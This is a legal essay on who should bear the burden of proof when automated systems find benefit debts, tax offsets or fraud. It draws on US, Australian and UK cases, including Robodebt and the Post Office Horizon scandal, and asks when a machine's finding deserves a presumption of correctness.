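# Who should bear the burden of proof when AI systems decide benefits, tax and visas

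## What a burden of proof is and where administrative law places it

The burden of proof is the set of rules that determine who must prove a disputed fact and who loses if nobody can. Most people know it from criminal trials, where the prosecution carries it, but it also decides many disputes between a person and a government agency, such as whether someone was overpaid benefits, owes more tax, or lied to get a visa. Computers now produce many of the findings behind these disputes. An automated determination is an official finding about a person that a computer system makes or largely settles, whether by fixed rules, data matching or machine learning. The law has to settle who must prove such a finding right or wrong.

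Suppose a benefits agency writes to a woman who drew a student allowance nine years ago while working shifts in a café. A computer has compared her old benefit file with tax records and calculated that she was overpaid $2,300. Her allowance depended on what she earned in each fortnight, but the tax records show only a yearly total, so the payslips would settle the matter. Nobody has them, because she threw hers away, the café has closed, and the agency never kept copies. The burden of proof determines whether she or the agency loses when the evidence is missing.

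The Federal Court of Australia decided a similar real case in 2025. Chaplin had reported his net income instead of his gross while receiving a benefit called Youth Allowance. By the time of the dispute, no surviving evidence showed in which of two benefit fortnights he had earned the under-reported money. The court held that he owed a debt anyway, because the legislation did not allow a decision-maker to ignore income he had plainly received. The café worker's yearly total leaves more uncertain, because she might have earned all of it in the summer, when she drew no allowance.

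### Two burdens, a standard and a presumption

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties. One, the burden of persuasion, is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. This duty matters most to the café worker, who in that case would pay $2,300 if she bore the burden but nothing if the agency did.

The burden of production is lighter. It is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider an issue at all (British courts say "evidential burden"). It can pass back and forth within one hearing, while the burden of persuasion ordinarily stays with the same party. If the agency produces the tax record and the woman answers with a bank statement, or just her recollection that she only worked summers, the agency then needs evidence to answer hers.

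The standard of proof is separate from the burden of proof and sets how sure the decision-maker must be. The usual civil standard is "more likely than not", which American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. "Clear and convincing" evidence is a higher standard, and the criminal standard is higher again. A presumption is a rule that requires the decision-maker to treat a fact as true until the other side offers enough evidence against it, though a conclusive presumption allows no such evidence.

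A person can win on every one of these formal rules and still lose money. The practical burden falls on whoever loses if nobody does anything further. *Taxpayer's fight with the ATO highlights systemic issues with automated offsets* (Partis, 2025) reports the case of Charmaine McNair. The Australian Taxation Office took $4,660 from her 2024 tax return to put towards old family-benefit debts. Together with other debts, this cut her credit from $10,771 to $860. An officer of the benefits agency told her the agency had no authority to review the offset because the tax commissioner had made it, and a tribunal dismissed her application. Because the state already had the money, McNair had to find someone willing to hear her case.

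### The American starting rule

Under United States federal law, "the proponent of a rule or order has the burden of proof" unless a statute provides otherwise. This rule comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 and is now in 5 U.S.C. 556(d). The meaning of "burden of proof" in the Act was disputed for almost fifty years, until the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) that it means the burden of persuasion.

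The Department of Labor, which handled claims from sick miners and injured dock workers, had been following a "true doubt" rule, under which the claimant won if the evidence was evenly balanced. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, won benefits this way after a judge found the two sides' evidence equally strong. So did the widow of Michael Santoro, who had hurt his back and neck at a shipping terminal and died of cancer not long after. Justice O'Connor, writing for six justices, traced "burden of proof" back to Massachusetts decisions of the 1830s and concluded that by 1946 lawyers generally took it to mean the burden of persuasion. A claimant is the proponent of the award she wants, so she must lose if the evidence is only balanced. Santoro's widow eventually lost because, according to the insurer American Equity Underwriters, the evidence was at best even when her claim was reconsidered.

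The Court left in place the presumptions that Congress and the Department had written to help claimants. One of them presumes that a miner who has black lung disease and worked in the mines for ten years got the disease from that work, unless someone shows otherwise. But such rules have limits. American Equity Underwriters notes that the presumptions in the dock workers' statute shift only the burden of producing evidence.

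Justice Souter, dissenting with two colleagues, thought Congress had meant the burden of production. The committee reports described a burden of "coming forward" that several parties might carry at once, whereas two parties can't both carry the burden of persuasion on the same point. He also cited a 1945 complaint by New York bar associations that it was unclear who the "proponent" of an order was in a licence hearing, since it would apparently be the applicant if the order granted the licence and the agency if it refused. The majority in *Greenwich Collieries* did not address this problem, which matters a good deal for automated debts. The natural answer is that the agency is the proponent, since it wants an order that the woman owes $2,300. But because she asked for the hearing, she could easily be treated as the party with something to prove.

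Section 556(d) applies only to federal hearings that a statute requires an agency to decide on a formal record, and Congress can override it. States hold the hearings on Medicaid and cash assistance, largely under their own procedural law.

In *Steadman v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court read the same section as setting the standard of proof at "more likely than not". The Commission had found that Steadman, a mutual fund manager, broke the antifraud laws, and had permanently barred him from working with investment advisers. He argued that such a severe penalty, based on such circumstantial evidence, required clear and convincing proof. The Court replied that Congress had already chosen the lower standard and that judges should not decide whether that choice was wise. It also described a standard of proof as something that "allocates the risk of error". A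 higher standard prevents more false findings but also prevents more true ones.

### When the statute is silent

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows how the burden of persuasion can decide a close case. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, thought the education plan that a Maryland school district offered him was inadequate. The special-education statute gave them a hearing but left open who bore the burden of persuasion. The hearing judge put it on the parents, found the evidence close, and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents.

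Justice O'Connor, again for six justices, started from the default rule that the party seeking relief must prove its case, and found nothing in the statute to change it. She doubted the rule would affect many outcomes, since the evidence is rarely evenly balanced, and she noted that a hearing already cost schools roughly $8,000 to $12,000. The parents' best argument was that the district knew far more than they did. She answered that Congress had addressed this imbalance by letting parents inspect the child's records, obtain an independent evaluation at public expense, and recover their lawyers' fees if they won. Justice Stevens joined her partly because he thought courts should presume that school officials do their jobs properly, an idea related to what lawyers call the presumption of regularity.

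Justice Ginsburg would have put the burden on the district. She had joined the majority in *Greenwich Collieries*, and she still accepted that claimants under ordinary welfare legislation must prove that they qualify. She argued that special education was different because the law obliged the district to offer each child a suitable plan. The district also knew about similar children and had control over the key witnesses, so it was much better placed to show that it had met this duty. She also thought the burden changed how officials behave. According to the Schaffers' lawyer, the district offered Brian the right services only once it had the burden of proof. One family's account, given by its own lawyer, is weak evidence, but the effect is plausible because officials who expect to have to justify a decision have a reason to get it right the first time.

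The majority's reasoning may not carry over to the café worker. *Schaffer* rests on parents having the records and an expert, and someone with a computer-generated debt may have neither. The claim that evidence is rarely evenly balanced looks weaker too. Justice Breyer, who would have left the question to the states, called the burden of proof a relatively minor issue, but the case before him had involved three days of hearing, ten witnesses and more than fifty exhibits. A dispute over nine-year-old wages may involve one tax record and one person's memory. The reason behind the default rule also seems to favour her. The treatise that O'Connor quoted puts the burden on the plaintiff as the one who "generally seeks to change the present state of affairs". Nobody had asked the café worker for anything before the letter came, so the agency seems to be the one seeking change.

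A legislature can usually change these rules because, as the Court observed, who bears the burden of persuasion outside criminal law is not normally a constitutional question.

### Australian tribunals: no burden, but still a loser

Australians who dispute a federal benefits decision can go to a tribunal that makes the decision afresh. For decades this was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. It is now the Administrative Review Tribunal, and National Legal Aid (2025) made a submission about how it handles social security cases. No party formally bears a burden of proof in either tribunal.

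The classic statement on the burden of proof in administrative law comes from Justice Woodward in *McDonald v Director-General of Social Security* (1984), a case about a cancelled invalid pension. The Federal Court of Australia quoted it at length in *Comcare v Nichols* (1999). Woodward regarded the burden of proof as a device that courts had developed for litigation between parties. He said a tribunal deciding in the administrator's place should be cautious about using it, and should not presume that the administrator was right either. If the tribunal is still unsure after considering the evidence, it has to analyse carefully what it is deciding. When the question is whether to cancel a pension because circumstances have changed, a tribunal in doubt has not reached the state of mind that the statute requires, so the pension continues. When the question is whether the person ever qualified,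 the same doubt means the pension does not continue.

*Nichols* shows that doubt can help or hurt the same claimant, depending on which condition it concerns. Dawn Nichols, a typist in a broadcaster's newsroom, received compensation for repetitive strain injury from 1985 until the compensation authority, Comcare, stopped it in 1996. The tribunal found that the strain injury had gone and that she now had a degenerative neck condition. Even after hearing from her and fourteen other witnesses, it could not tell whether her work had contributed to the neck condition, and it gave her the benefit of the doubt. The Federal Court reversed that decision. Doubt about the strain injury would have helped her, since Comcare wanted to end payments it had already accepted, but no one had yet accepted the neck condition as part of her claim, so doubt about its cause counted against her.

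On the question of who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced, a "practical onus" is mostly a burden of persuasion under another name. The Federal Court of Australia more or less conceded this in *Brackenreg v Comcare* (2010), when it approved a tribunal's use of a practical onus but denied that any legal or evidential onus exists. The hearing itself runs differently, because the tribunal can inform itself as it sees fit and the agency might not attend. In the first round of Chaplin's tribunal case, the department took no part, which the government's submissions to the High Court of Australia (2026) describe as usual practice.

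### Why a burden falls where it does

Judges and scholars rely on a few reasons for placing a burden, and these often conflict. The oldest is that the party who wants to change things should bear it. Another is that it should fall on the party who holds the evidence. Courts sometimes say it is unfair to make a litigant prove facts that only the opponent knows, though the majority in *Schaffer* called this principle far from universal. In benefit cases, the principle can favor either side. The café worker knows better than anyone when she worked, but the agency knows how its program reached $2,300 and may have legal powers to get records that she could never obtain.

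Chaplin's lawyers made a version of this point in their submissions to the High Court of Australia (2026), denying that the missing evidence lay peculiarly within his power. The department had used a statutory notice to demand records of his dates and hours from his former employer, but only in February 2024, well over three years after its internal review. Chaplin had also waited more than three years to go to the tribunal. Such delays destroy evidence whichever side is to blame, and a burden of persuasion gives the party who bears it a reason to look for records early.

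Likelihood is a third consideration. If most miners with ten years underground and black lung disease got it from the mines, presuming so saves everyone trouble and is usually right. People make the same argument for computers, saying that the machine is usually right and the person should therefore have to disprove its finding. A flag is a system's output marking a person as probably ineligible, overpaid, non-compliant or dishonest. The base rate is the share of all the people checked who really are so. The false-positive rate is the share of blameless people whom the system flags, and precision is the share of flagged people who are flagged correctly. The argument for computers depends on high precision. A low false-positive rate doesn't establish that, because false alarms can outnumber real cases when the base rate is low.

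The last consideration is which mistake is worse. Australia's old repatriation law for war veterans went about as far as a law can to avoid wrongful refusals. As Justice Murphy explained, officials had to grant a veteran's claim unless they were satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that there were insufficient grounds for it, so a veteran could win even when his claim was probably bad. *Lifting Burdens*, a 2008 American article by Brodoff, a former chief administrative law judge, proposed a rule nearly as strong for public assistance. The state would bear both burdens, by clear and convincing evidence, whenever it refused, cut, ended or sought to recover a needs-based benefit. Brodoff pointed to the hunger and homelessness that can follow a wrongful loss of benefits, and to how few people have help at the hearing. In Washington State, only 286 of the 1,736 people who had a hearing in the year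 to June 2006 were represented. The proposal is less persuasive for new applications. An agency that has never met an applicant would have to disprove facts about her household that she could quickly establish, and wrongful payments would rise along with rightful ones.

This is why the default burden of proof differs between applications, terminations and debts. An applicant wants something new and usually holds the relevant facts, so doubt ordinarily counts against her, as in *Greenwich Collieries* and the second half of Woodward's analysis. In a termination, the agency wants the change and the recipient is living on the money, so payments should continue when there is doubt, at least where the agency argues that circumstances have changed.

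The burden is harder to place when the agency claims a debt. The agency wants to disturb a settled payment, often years later, after the person has spent the money and lost the papers, so a debt seems to raise the same concerns as a termination, only more strongly. Yet the agency's lawyers can reply that the question is whether she was entitled to that fortnight's allowance, and *McDonald* appears to resolve doubts of that kind against the recipient. The better view is probably that the decision under review is whether a debt exists, so a tribunal that can't tell has not been satisfied that there is one. One issue in Chaplin's High Court appeal was whether the department had to be positively satisfied that he was not entitled to a particular payment, and the Australian Parliament has meanwhile passed an Act meant to validate the department's methods retrospectively. His case also suggests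 that a court will be much readier to find a debt when missing payslips leave doubt only about when an overpayment arose and how large it was than when they leave doubt about whether there was one at all.

### What kind of machine

What has to be proved also depends on how the computer got its answer. Some systems apply fixed rules, such as reducing a payment by a formula when income exceeds a threshold. Anyone with the rule and the inputs can redo the calculation. Data matching looks for discrepancies between records held by different bodies, so the usual worry is whether the two records describe the same person, the same period and the same thing. *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance* (Zajko, 2023) gives a Dutch example from the mid-2000s, in which officials looked for fraud by comparing a home's water use with the number of people who claimed to live there. A mismatch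 is a reason to ask questions, but a leaking pipe could also explain it.

Programmers train a machine learning model on past cases, and it finds statistical patterns that nobody wrote down as rules. It typically produces a score for how closely a person resembles people the agency previously caught. A high score may be a sensible reason to investigate someone, but it contains no evidence of what that person earned in a given fortnight.

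Most of the best-known scandals involved simple automation. Australia's Robodebt, which calculated welfare debts by averaging annual income over fortnights, needed only basic arithmetic. Zajko reasonably objects that people now call almost any automated procedure "AI", and argues that the main problems of automated welfare (suspicion of claimants, opaque decisions) are much older than machine learning. Even a simple program can produce systematic errors, in which one defect in the data, rule or model causes the same wrong result in many cases.

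Agencies now run all three kinds side by side. In autumn 2025, the barristers' magazine Counsel described the tools used by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. A minister had told Parliament in March 2025 that the department had deployed 58 automations, 38 of them still active, which had handled 44.46 million claims. Data matching looks for discrepancies with other departments' records. Since about 2022, a machine-learning tool called the Advances Model has scored requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, and passed those above a threshold to staff for review. Another tool scores every recipient of housing benefit and sends lists of names to local councils. The department was also piloting models for undeclared capital, self-employed earnings and claimants who live with a partner. Outsiders know rather little about how these tools work. Of nine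 welfare tools on a register kept by the charity Public Law Project, six were rated "low transparency" and none was rated above "medium".

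## Deciding whether a machine's finding should be presumed correct

An agency that brings a computer's finding to a tribunal will often argue that the tribunal should presume it correct until the person shows otherwise. If the tribunal agrees, the café worker has to produce evidence against the $2,300 before the agency has proved anything. The agency's lawyers can draw on two existing presumptions, though judges developed neither for programs that decide what a person owes. American courts presume that officials did their duty properly (the presumption of regularity), and English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly.

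### From a parish constable to a general assumption

*In Search of the Presumption of Regularity*, a 2022 law review article by Gavoor and Platt, traces the older presumption to narrow English cases such as *Rex v. Gordon* (1789). The prosecutor in that case had to prove that a parish constable had died while carrying out his public office. The court accepted evidence from witnesses who knew him as the constable, and did not require proof that the parish had properly elected him. The risk of a mistake was small, since people in a parish generally know who their constable is.

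Early American courts used the presumption in much the same way. They presumed that officials had served a subpoena properly, or that a patent met the statutory conditions even though the document didn't mention them. They also applied it to private companies, so it was not yet a privilege of government. At least one early case involved more than paperwork. A statute told customs collectors to detain any ship they believed was about to evade an embargo, and the U.S. Supreme Court presumed that the collector really held that belief, which was the whole legal basis for the seizure.

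Modern courts cite *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), which concerned foreign property that the United States had confiscated. Frank Polk, a State Department official, had signed orders for its disposal, and the government later attacked the deal in court. The Supreme Court held that judges presume officials have properly discharged their duties unless there is "clear evidence" to the contrary. It assumed that Polk had known the material facts, and it declined to review his reasons. Gavoor and Platt regard this as a fairly routine decision with "unfortunately broad dicta", meaning remarks unnecessary to the decision.

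Later courts expanded considerably on those remarks. Gavoor and Platt count at least fourteen distinct ways that courts now apply the presumption (they give fifteen in their introduction). One court uses it to presume that an agency has handed over its complete record, and another to presume that an official had authority to act. Judges rarely explain which version they are using, and one federal court described the presumption as "often-invoked, but never satisfactorily explained".

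Gavoor and Platt want to keep the presumption but narrow it. They argue that a challenger should be able to rebut it on a preponderance of the evidence, because the cases that suggest a higher standard never directly addressed the question. They would limit it to ministerial matters, which are acts that leave the official no real discretion, and would generally deny it to employees who are not officers of the United States. That last limit alone would exclude most benefits caseworkers.

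The ministerial limit is harder to apply to a computer than it looks. An agency could reasonably ask a tribunal to presume that its system logged a claim on the date shown, but not that the claimant was living with a partner, because someone has to judge that from evidence. The agency can argue that the arithmetic in a debt calculation is ministerial, and it is probably right, because applying a fixed formula leaves no room for discretion. But that argument does not extend to the choice of figures, and in the café worker's case the dispute is entirely about whether a yearly total can stand in for what she earned each fortnight.

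American case law already distinguishes between presuming that a record was properly made and presuming that its contents are true. In 2019 a federal judge ruled on the government's records in the case of Paracha, a detainee at Guantánamo Bay. Paracha needed clear evidence to rebut the presumption of regularity, but the ordinary standard still applied to whether the records' contents were true (Friedman 2019). A court can therefore presume that a report faithfully records what someone told an interrogator without presuming that the person told the truth. In the same way, a tribunal can presume that a printout is what the agency's program produced from its files without deciding whether the claimant was overpaid.

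### Whether the reasons carry over to software

Courts justify the presumption of regularity by citing "common experience" that officials mostly act lawfully. An official has learned the job, has superiors who can discipline her, and may notice when a file looks odd. These are decent reasons to expect her to act lawfully, but they don't apply to a program.

Software has a different but substantial claim to trust because it performs the same steps every time. If someone has tested a program properly, the test is better evidence about the next case than a clerk's good record would be. The argument depends on that test, because a programmer's misreading of a statute affects every case to which it applies, whereas a clerk's misreading of a file affects only one. Years of smooth operation are therefore very little evidence of accuracy unless someone has checked whether the decisions were correct.

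A computer can also work properly and still produce a wrong answer. Robodebt's averaging ran exactly as its programmers intended, but its answer could be wrong for someone with uneven earnings. In every such case, a tribunal would have been correct to presume that the computer was working, but this would not have helped it decide whether the person owed money.

Even where the presumption ordinarily applies, courts presume only that an agency followed a valid process and described it truthfully, as Kranz (2025) explains in *When Government Gets It Right*, a paper from Harvard's environmental and energy law program. They do not presume that the decision was reasonable or lawful. These courts are also reviewing a decision that the agency has already made and explained, whereas some tribunals decide afresh. In *McDonald*, Justice Woodward warned such tribunals against presuming that the administrator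 was right. Where the agency has the burden of persuasion on a debt, presuming that its finding is correct would shift much of that burden back to the debtor.

Legislatures and courts sometimes go further for particular kinds of finding. American tax assessments have their own presumption of correctness, and South Africa has treated bank checks on benefit applicants as conclusive. Those rules need their own justification, because the presumption of regularity does not provide one.

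The best case for some presumption is practical. Kranz notes that a presumption stops small procedural errors from paralysing an agency, and other scholars have said it spares courts from having to deal with too much procedural detail. An agency that handles millions of claims can't send a software engineer to every hearing, and most hearings would gain nothing if it did. These reasons support letting the agency prove its system once and then rely on that proof, but they don't explain why it should never have to prove the system at all.

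### England's presumption about computers

Under English law, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who offered computer evidence to show that the system was working properly. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform, concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose", and the repeal took effect in 2000, according to the Law Gazette. That left courts with a common-law presumption that the computer had been working properly. Mason (2025), a barrister and writer on electronic evidence, points out in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* that this presumption is rebuttable. In theory, then, the defendant only has to produce some evidence of a fault.

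The Post Office cases show how heavy that burden can be. Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, recorded the takings of Post Office branches, many of them run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office treated the money as missing. Biles (2025) reports in *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence* that this led to more than 700 prosecutions for crimes such as theft and false accounting. The technology lawyers' society SCL notes in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) that hundreds of the convictions were wrongful.

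A subpostmaster could offer little evidence to the contrary beyond saying that she had not taken the money and that the figures made no sense. Within a single branch, a software error looks much like a theft, and she could not see that other branches had similar unexplained shortfalls or check Fujitsu's records of known faults.

The presumption was only one cause. The Post Office also failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems, and a different rule of evidence would not have fixed that by itself. It is also unclear whether section 69 would have saved anyone. A manager who believed in Horizon would have certified that it was working, and in most branches, on most days, it was. Both the old rule and the new one treat "working properly" as a single yes-or-no question about a machine, but a court needs to know whether a particular figure, given how it was produced, is reliable enough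 to prove a particular fact.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions also prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters in connection with benefits fraud, with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Critics were still waiting in July 2026 for the department to finish reviewing the prosecutions. It is too early to assume that Horizon's faults affected those convictions too.

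In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a consultation, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), in which it conceded that the current principles were more than two decades old and asked whether to change them. The chief executive of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, said that the presumption had contributed to the Post Office miscarriages of justice. In the *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (2025), Lawal, Paul and colleagues, a team of legal academics, objected to both Section 69 and the presumption that replaced it. They called both rules "simply outdated" for systems whose outputs are probabilities, which police and prosecutors now use for tasks such as identifying suspects from biometric data. This seems right, because a facial-recognition program that is working perfectly will still name the wrong person some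 of the time, so proof that it was working does little to show that a particular match is correct.

The consultation closed on 15 April 2025, and in September 2026 the government's website still listed it only as closed. Anyone relying on or challenging the presumption should check whether ministers have since responded. The consultation covers only criminal proceedings in England and Wales, so a reform based on it would not directly bind a benefits tribunal.

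### How an agency could earn the presumption

Kranz's paper suggests presuming an agency's findings correct when its decisions show signs of a sound process. Trusting every system or requiring a certificate would both let bad systems through. Kranz adapted the idea from an essay by Patricia Wald, a federal appeals judge, on what judges expect of government lawyers. In Kranz's version, an agency's decisions should show competence, come with an explanation, rest on true reasons, have a valid legal basis, and be consistent with earlier decisions unless the agency explains the change.

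Kranz was writing about regulations and policy decisions, not software, but each part has an equivalent that an agency could put on file for an automated system.

| Part of Kranz's framework | What the agency should have on file | What should defeat the presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | A validation study that checked the system's results against the true facts in similar cases | The agency tested only whether the program ran, or tested it on a different group of people |
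| Explanation | The inputs, the rule or score, and the steps that lead from one to the other | Staff can't reconstruct the result |
| Credibility | A log of known errors, complaints and overturned decisions | The agency left known faults out of its account to the tribunal |
| Valid basis | A note that ties each step to the words of the statute | The program measures something other than what the law makes relevant |
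| Consistency | A version record that identifies the program and data behind this finding | A later version gives a different answer and nobody can explain why |

Human checks belong under competence, but only if the agency can show what the checkers looked at.

The version record is perhaps the item that agencies will most often lack. Suppose a tribunal hears a dispute in 2026 about a debt that a program calculated in 2023, and programmers have changed the program eleven times since. A validation study of the current version may not show how reliable the version that produced the debt was. Without the version record, nobody can tell which test results apply.

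In the café worker's case, the agency might meet most of the criteria in the table. Its program adds correctly, it has kept its logs, and staff can explain every step. But it fails the "valid basis" criterion, because the program used a yearly total for a fortnightly test. The tribunal could therefore presume that the tax office's total is genuine and that the agency copied it accurately, but it should not presume that she earned any particular amount in any fortnight. A machine-learning score would fail in the same way, however well the agency had validated it.

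The framework leaves open who must produce evidence first. Kranz says that good process warrants the presumption, but also that under existing law a challenger must bring clear evidence of irregularity to overcome it. These positions are compatible in ordinary litigation, because the agency's record is before the court and a well-funded opponent can search it for contradictions. But a benefit claimant has no copy of the validation study or the error log. If she must show irregularity before she can get them, the presumption is nearly conclusive in practice.

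So the agency should first produce evidence that its system is reliable. It might file this evidence once for each version of the system, and tribunals could consult it in every case where the system's output matters. The objection that this amounts to proof rather than a presumption has some force, but the agency still gains a lot. It does not have to prove the system's reliability again at each hearing, and unless the person raises a specific challenge, the system's finding can be enough evidence to require an answer.

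After that, the presumption should shift only the burden of production. Once the woman answers with evidence of her own, the tribunal should weigh all the evidence in the usual way, with the burden of persuasion where it was before. Requiring clear evidence from her would mean asking the person who knows least about the system to prove something about it.

### American courts that have withdrawn their trust

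Until recently, American judges seldom found that a challenger had overcome the presumption of regularity. That has changed since President Trump's second term began in January 2025. The law and policy journal Just Security keeps the main tally, *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025). When it first appeared in September 2025, it listed 16 cases in which courts were concerned that the government was not complying with their orders, and over 35 in which they distrusted the government's information. By November the numbers were 26 and over 60.

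Ryan Goodman, a law professor and co-editor of the journal, gave the latest totals in July 2026 in Conversations with Bill Kristol's *The Trump Administration, the Supreme Court, and the Rule of Law* (2026). He reported 34 cases of noncompliance and over 90 involving false information. His team counts petitions against immigration detention separately and had found noncompliance in more than 700 of those.

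These figures count cases in which judges expressed a concern, a wider category than cases in which a judge formally held the presumption rebutted. ProPublica, which reviewed hundreds of cases for an article in July 2026, found just over 40 in which judges named the presumption while criticising the government's lawyers. About half came from a group of districts that includes Washington, Maryland and Virginia, where many challenges to the administration begin. Goodman is also an open critic who speaks of "radical lawlessness". But Republican presidents, including Trump, appointed several of the judges, and the reports quote the judges at length.

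The Justice Department replied that its lawyers act with integrity, and the district's chief judge overturned on appeal one of the early rulings that ProPublica describes. Some people outside the administration also want to preserve the presumption. Andrew Mergen, who spent three decades at the department, defended it in the Harvard Gazette's *Voice of DOJ experience makes case for ‘deference doctrine’* (2025).

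In most of these disputes, a judge suspects that officials have hidden their real reason for sacking staff or punishing a university. A benefits program, by contrast, can use a bad formula without anyone having lied. A few of the rulings are closer to that situation. In one immigration case, the government filed a document that recorded a detainee's conviction for possessing marijuana in 2009, when he would have been four years old. In another, Judge Lauren King held that numerous factual errors and the government's conflicting statements had "dislodged" the presumption. Her reasoning would help a claimant because it depends on whether the government's information was accurate and doesn't require proof of a bad motive.

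### What *Trump v. Cook* decided

Some commentators have treated a June 2026 Supreme Court decision as the end of the presumption. President Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The statute allows the president to remove a governor only "for cause".

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes a fairly narrow holding. By five votes to four, the Court refused to suspend an order that kept Cook in her job while she sued. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that courts can review such a removal, that the statute's protection is constitutional, and that the president had to give Cook notice and a hearing first, which he had not done. The hearing could be on paper. The Court did not fully define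 "cause" or decide whether the allegation was true. The Research Service's account does not mention the presumption of regularity.

The wider reading rests on a passage in which Roberts wrote that a court's review is deferential, but that judges need not show "a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". He had used the same line in 2019, when the Court found that officials had contrived their reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. In *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* (Just Security, August 2026), Goodman and Jake Morganstein-Foley argue that by repeating the line, the Court rejected the government's plea for the presumption and allowed judges to ask whether a president's stated reason is a pretext. They cite Justice Thomas's dissent, in which he relied on *Chemical Foundation* to argue that the Court had to presume the president's reasons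 valid. Adrian Vermeule, a conservative law professor who dislikes the decision, also thinks it weakened the presumption.

Their article mentions a more cautious interpretation, in which the Court set a high threshold for "cause" without approving any inquiry into the president's motives. Other evidence also supports caution. Jordan Ascher wrote a day later, in *What the Presumption of Regularity’s Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action* (Just Security), that the Supreme Court has not explicitly addressed the presumption since Trump's second term began. Goodman himself sounded different in July, ten days after the decision, when he told Kristol that nothing suggested the majority had stopped presuming the administration's good faith.

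Lower courts may settle the matter through how they use the line about naiveté. Hutzler's *‘Furious’ judges are tired of assuming Trump administration’s good faith* reported in October 2026 that one judge quoted it when blocking the White House's press ban. But judges were already quoting it before *Cook*, so this is weak evidence that *Cook* changed anything.

*Cook* helps a lawyer with an automated debt case less than the headlines suggest. It is useful mainly as a recent example of the Court insisting that a person accused hear the allegation and have a chance to answer it before the government acts, though that requirement came from the law on officials with fixed terms. The case does not directly support the idea that a court should distrust a computer.

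### Whether a human signature restores the presumption

Agencies often answer doubts about a system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. They argue that if a caseworker approved the debt, the tribunal is reviewing an official's act, and the presumption of regularity applies as it would to any other official act.

As Ascher recounts, the Supreme Court held nearly a century ago that if an official act is valid only when certain earlier steps have been taken, the act is presumptive proof that they were. In *Chemical Foundation*, the Court likewise took the signature of an official, Polk, to mean that he knew the material facts. By the same reasoning, a court would infer that a caseworker who signed a decision had examined the evidence and agreed with the result.

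The strength of that inference depends on the official's working conditions. A caseworker who has the payslips, an hour to spend and the authority to reject the computer's result is making a decision. If she sees only a name and an amount, and her manager expects her to clear a hundred cases a day, her signature shows only that she saw the case. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking automation bias. Even an official without this bias can't correct a fault that doesn't show in the material she has. Careful, sceptical and well-trained officials approving the café worker's debt still could not have worked out from the yearly total which months she worked.

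A signature under oath doesn't guarantee much either. Just Security's study lists several cases in which judges found the government's sworn declarations false or misleading. After the government repeatedly violated court orders in New Jersey, Judge Christine O'Hearn sensibly decided to accept its statements of fact only if someone made them under oath and from personal knowledge. Few caseworkers could meet the second condition for a computer's finding about someone's earnings, because they know only what the screen displayed.

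An agency that wants credit for human review should be able to show that the review catches mistakes. The share of flags that staff reject isn't enough, because it doesn't measure how many mistakes they missed. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people and caseworkers clear 20 of them, a rejection rate of 2 percent. The system may have been right about the other 980, or it may have been wrong about 300 people, of whom the caseworkers noticed only 20.

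An agency can tell these apart by adding to the queue some cases it already knows to be wrong. If staff catch nearly all of 50 planted errors, their approval is some evidence that a finding is correct. If they catch three, as they would at the rate in the second example, it is very little evidence. The planted errors have to resemble the ones that matter, including errors in the data as well as obvious slips like a misspelt name. The agency must also remove the planted cases before any letter goes out.

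In an individual case, the tribunal can ask for the caseworker's note, which should record what she looked at besides the computer's output and why that evidence persuaded her. The tribunal can then weigh her reasons like any other evidence. If she recorded only that she confirmed the system's result, her signature gives the tribunal no evidence beyond the result itself.

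## Calculating which allocation does the least harm

Any rule about who must prove a computer's finding will make some people repay money they never owed and let others keep money they did owe. A legislature can estimate how many of each kind of mistake a rule will produce and decide how much each kind matters.

### How sure a tribunal should be

Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that the agency overpaid someone. Let C1 be the cost of a wrong adverse finding and C2 the cost of missing a real overpayment, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the tribunal finds against the person, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If it finds in her favour, the expected cost is p × C2. Finding against her does less harm only when (1 − p) × C1 is smaller than p × C2, which rearranges to:

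p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The American law professor John Kaplan proposed this rule for courts in 1968, and Ligertwood's *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976) reproduces his derivation. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, the ordinary civil standard. If convicting an innocent man is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the ratio usually credited to the jurist William Blackstone, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. A ratio of three to one gives 75 percent, which Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) loosely associates with "clear and convincing" evidence, citing a survey in which federal judges put that standard at 75 percent on average.

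The threshold of proof depends only on the ratio between the harm of a wrong finding and the harm of a missed one. If both harms rise tenfold, the threshold stays the same. High stakes, a common argument for stronger proof, don't justify it by themselves because, as Kaplow points out, they can make a missed case worse too. An advocate who wants a higher standard has to show that a wrong finding is worse than a missed one.

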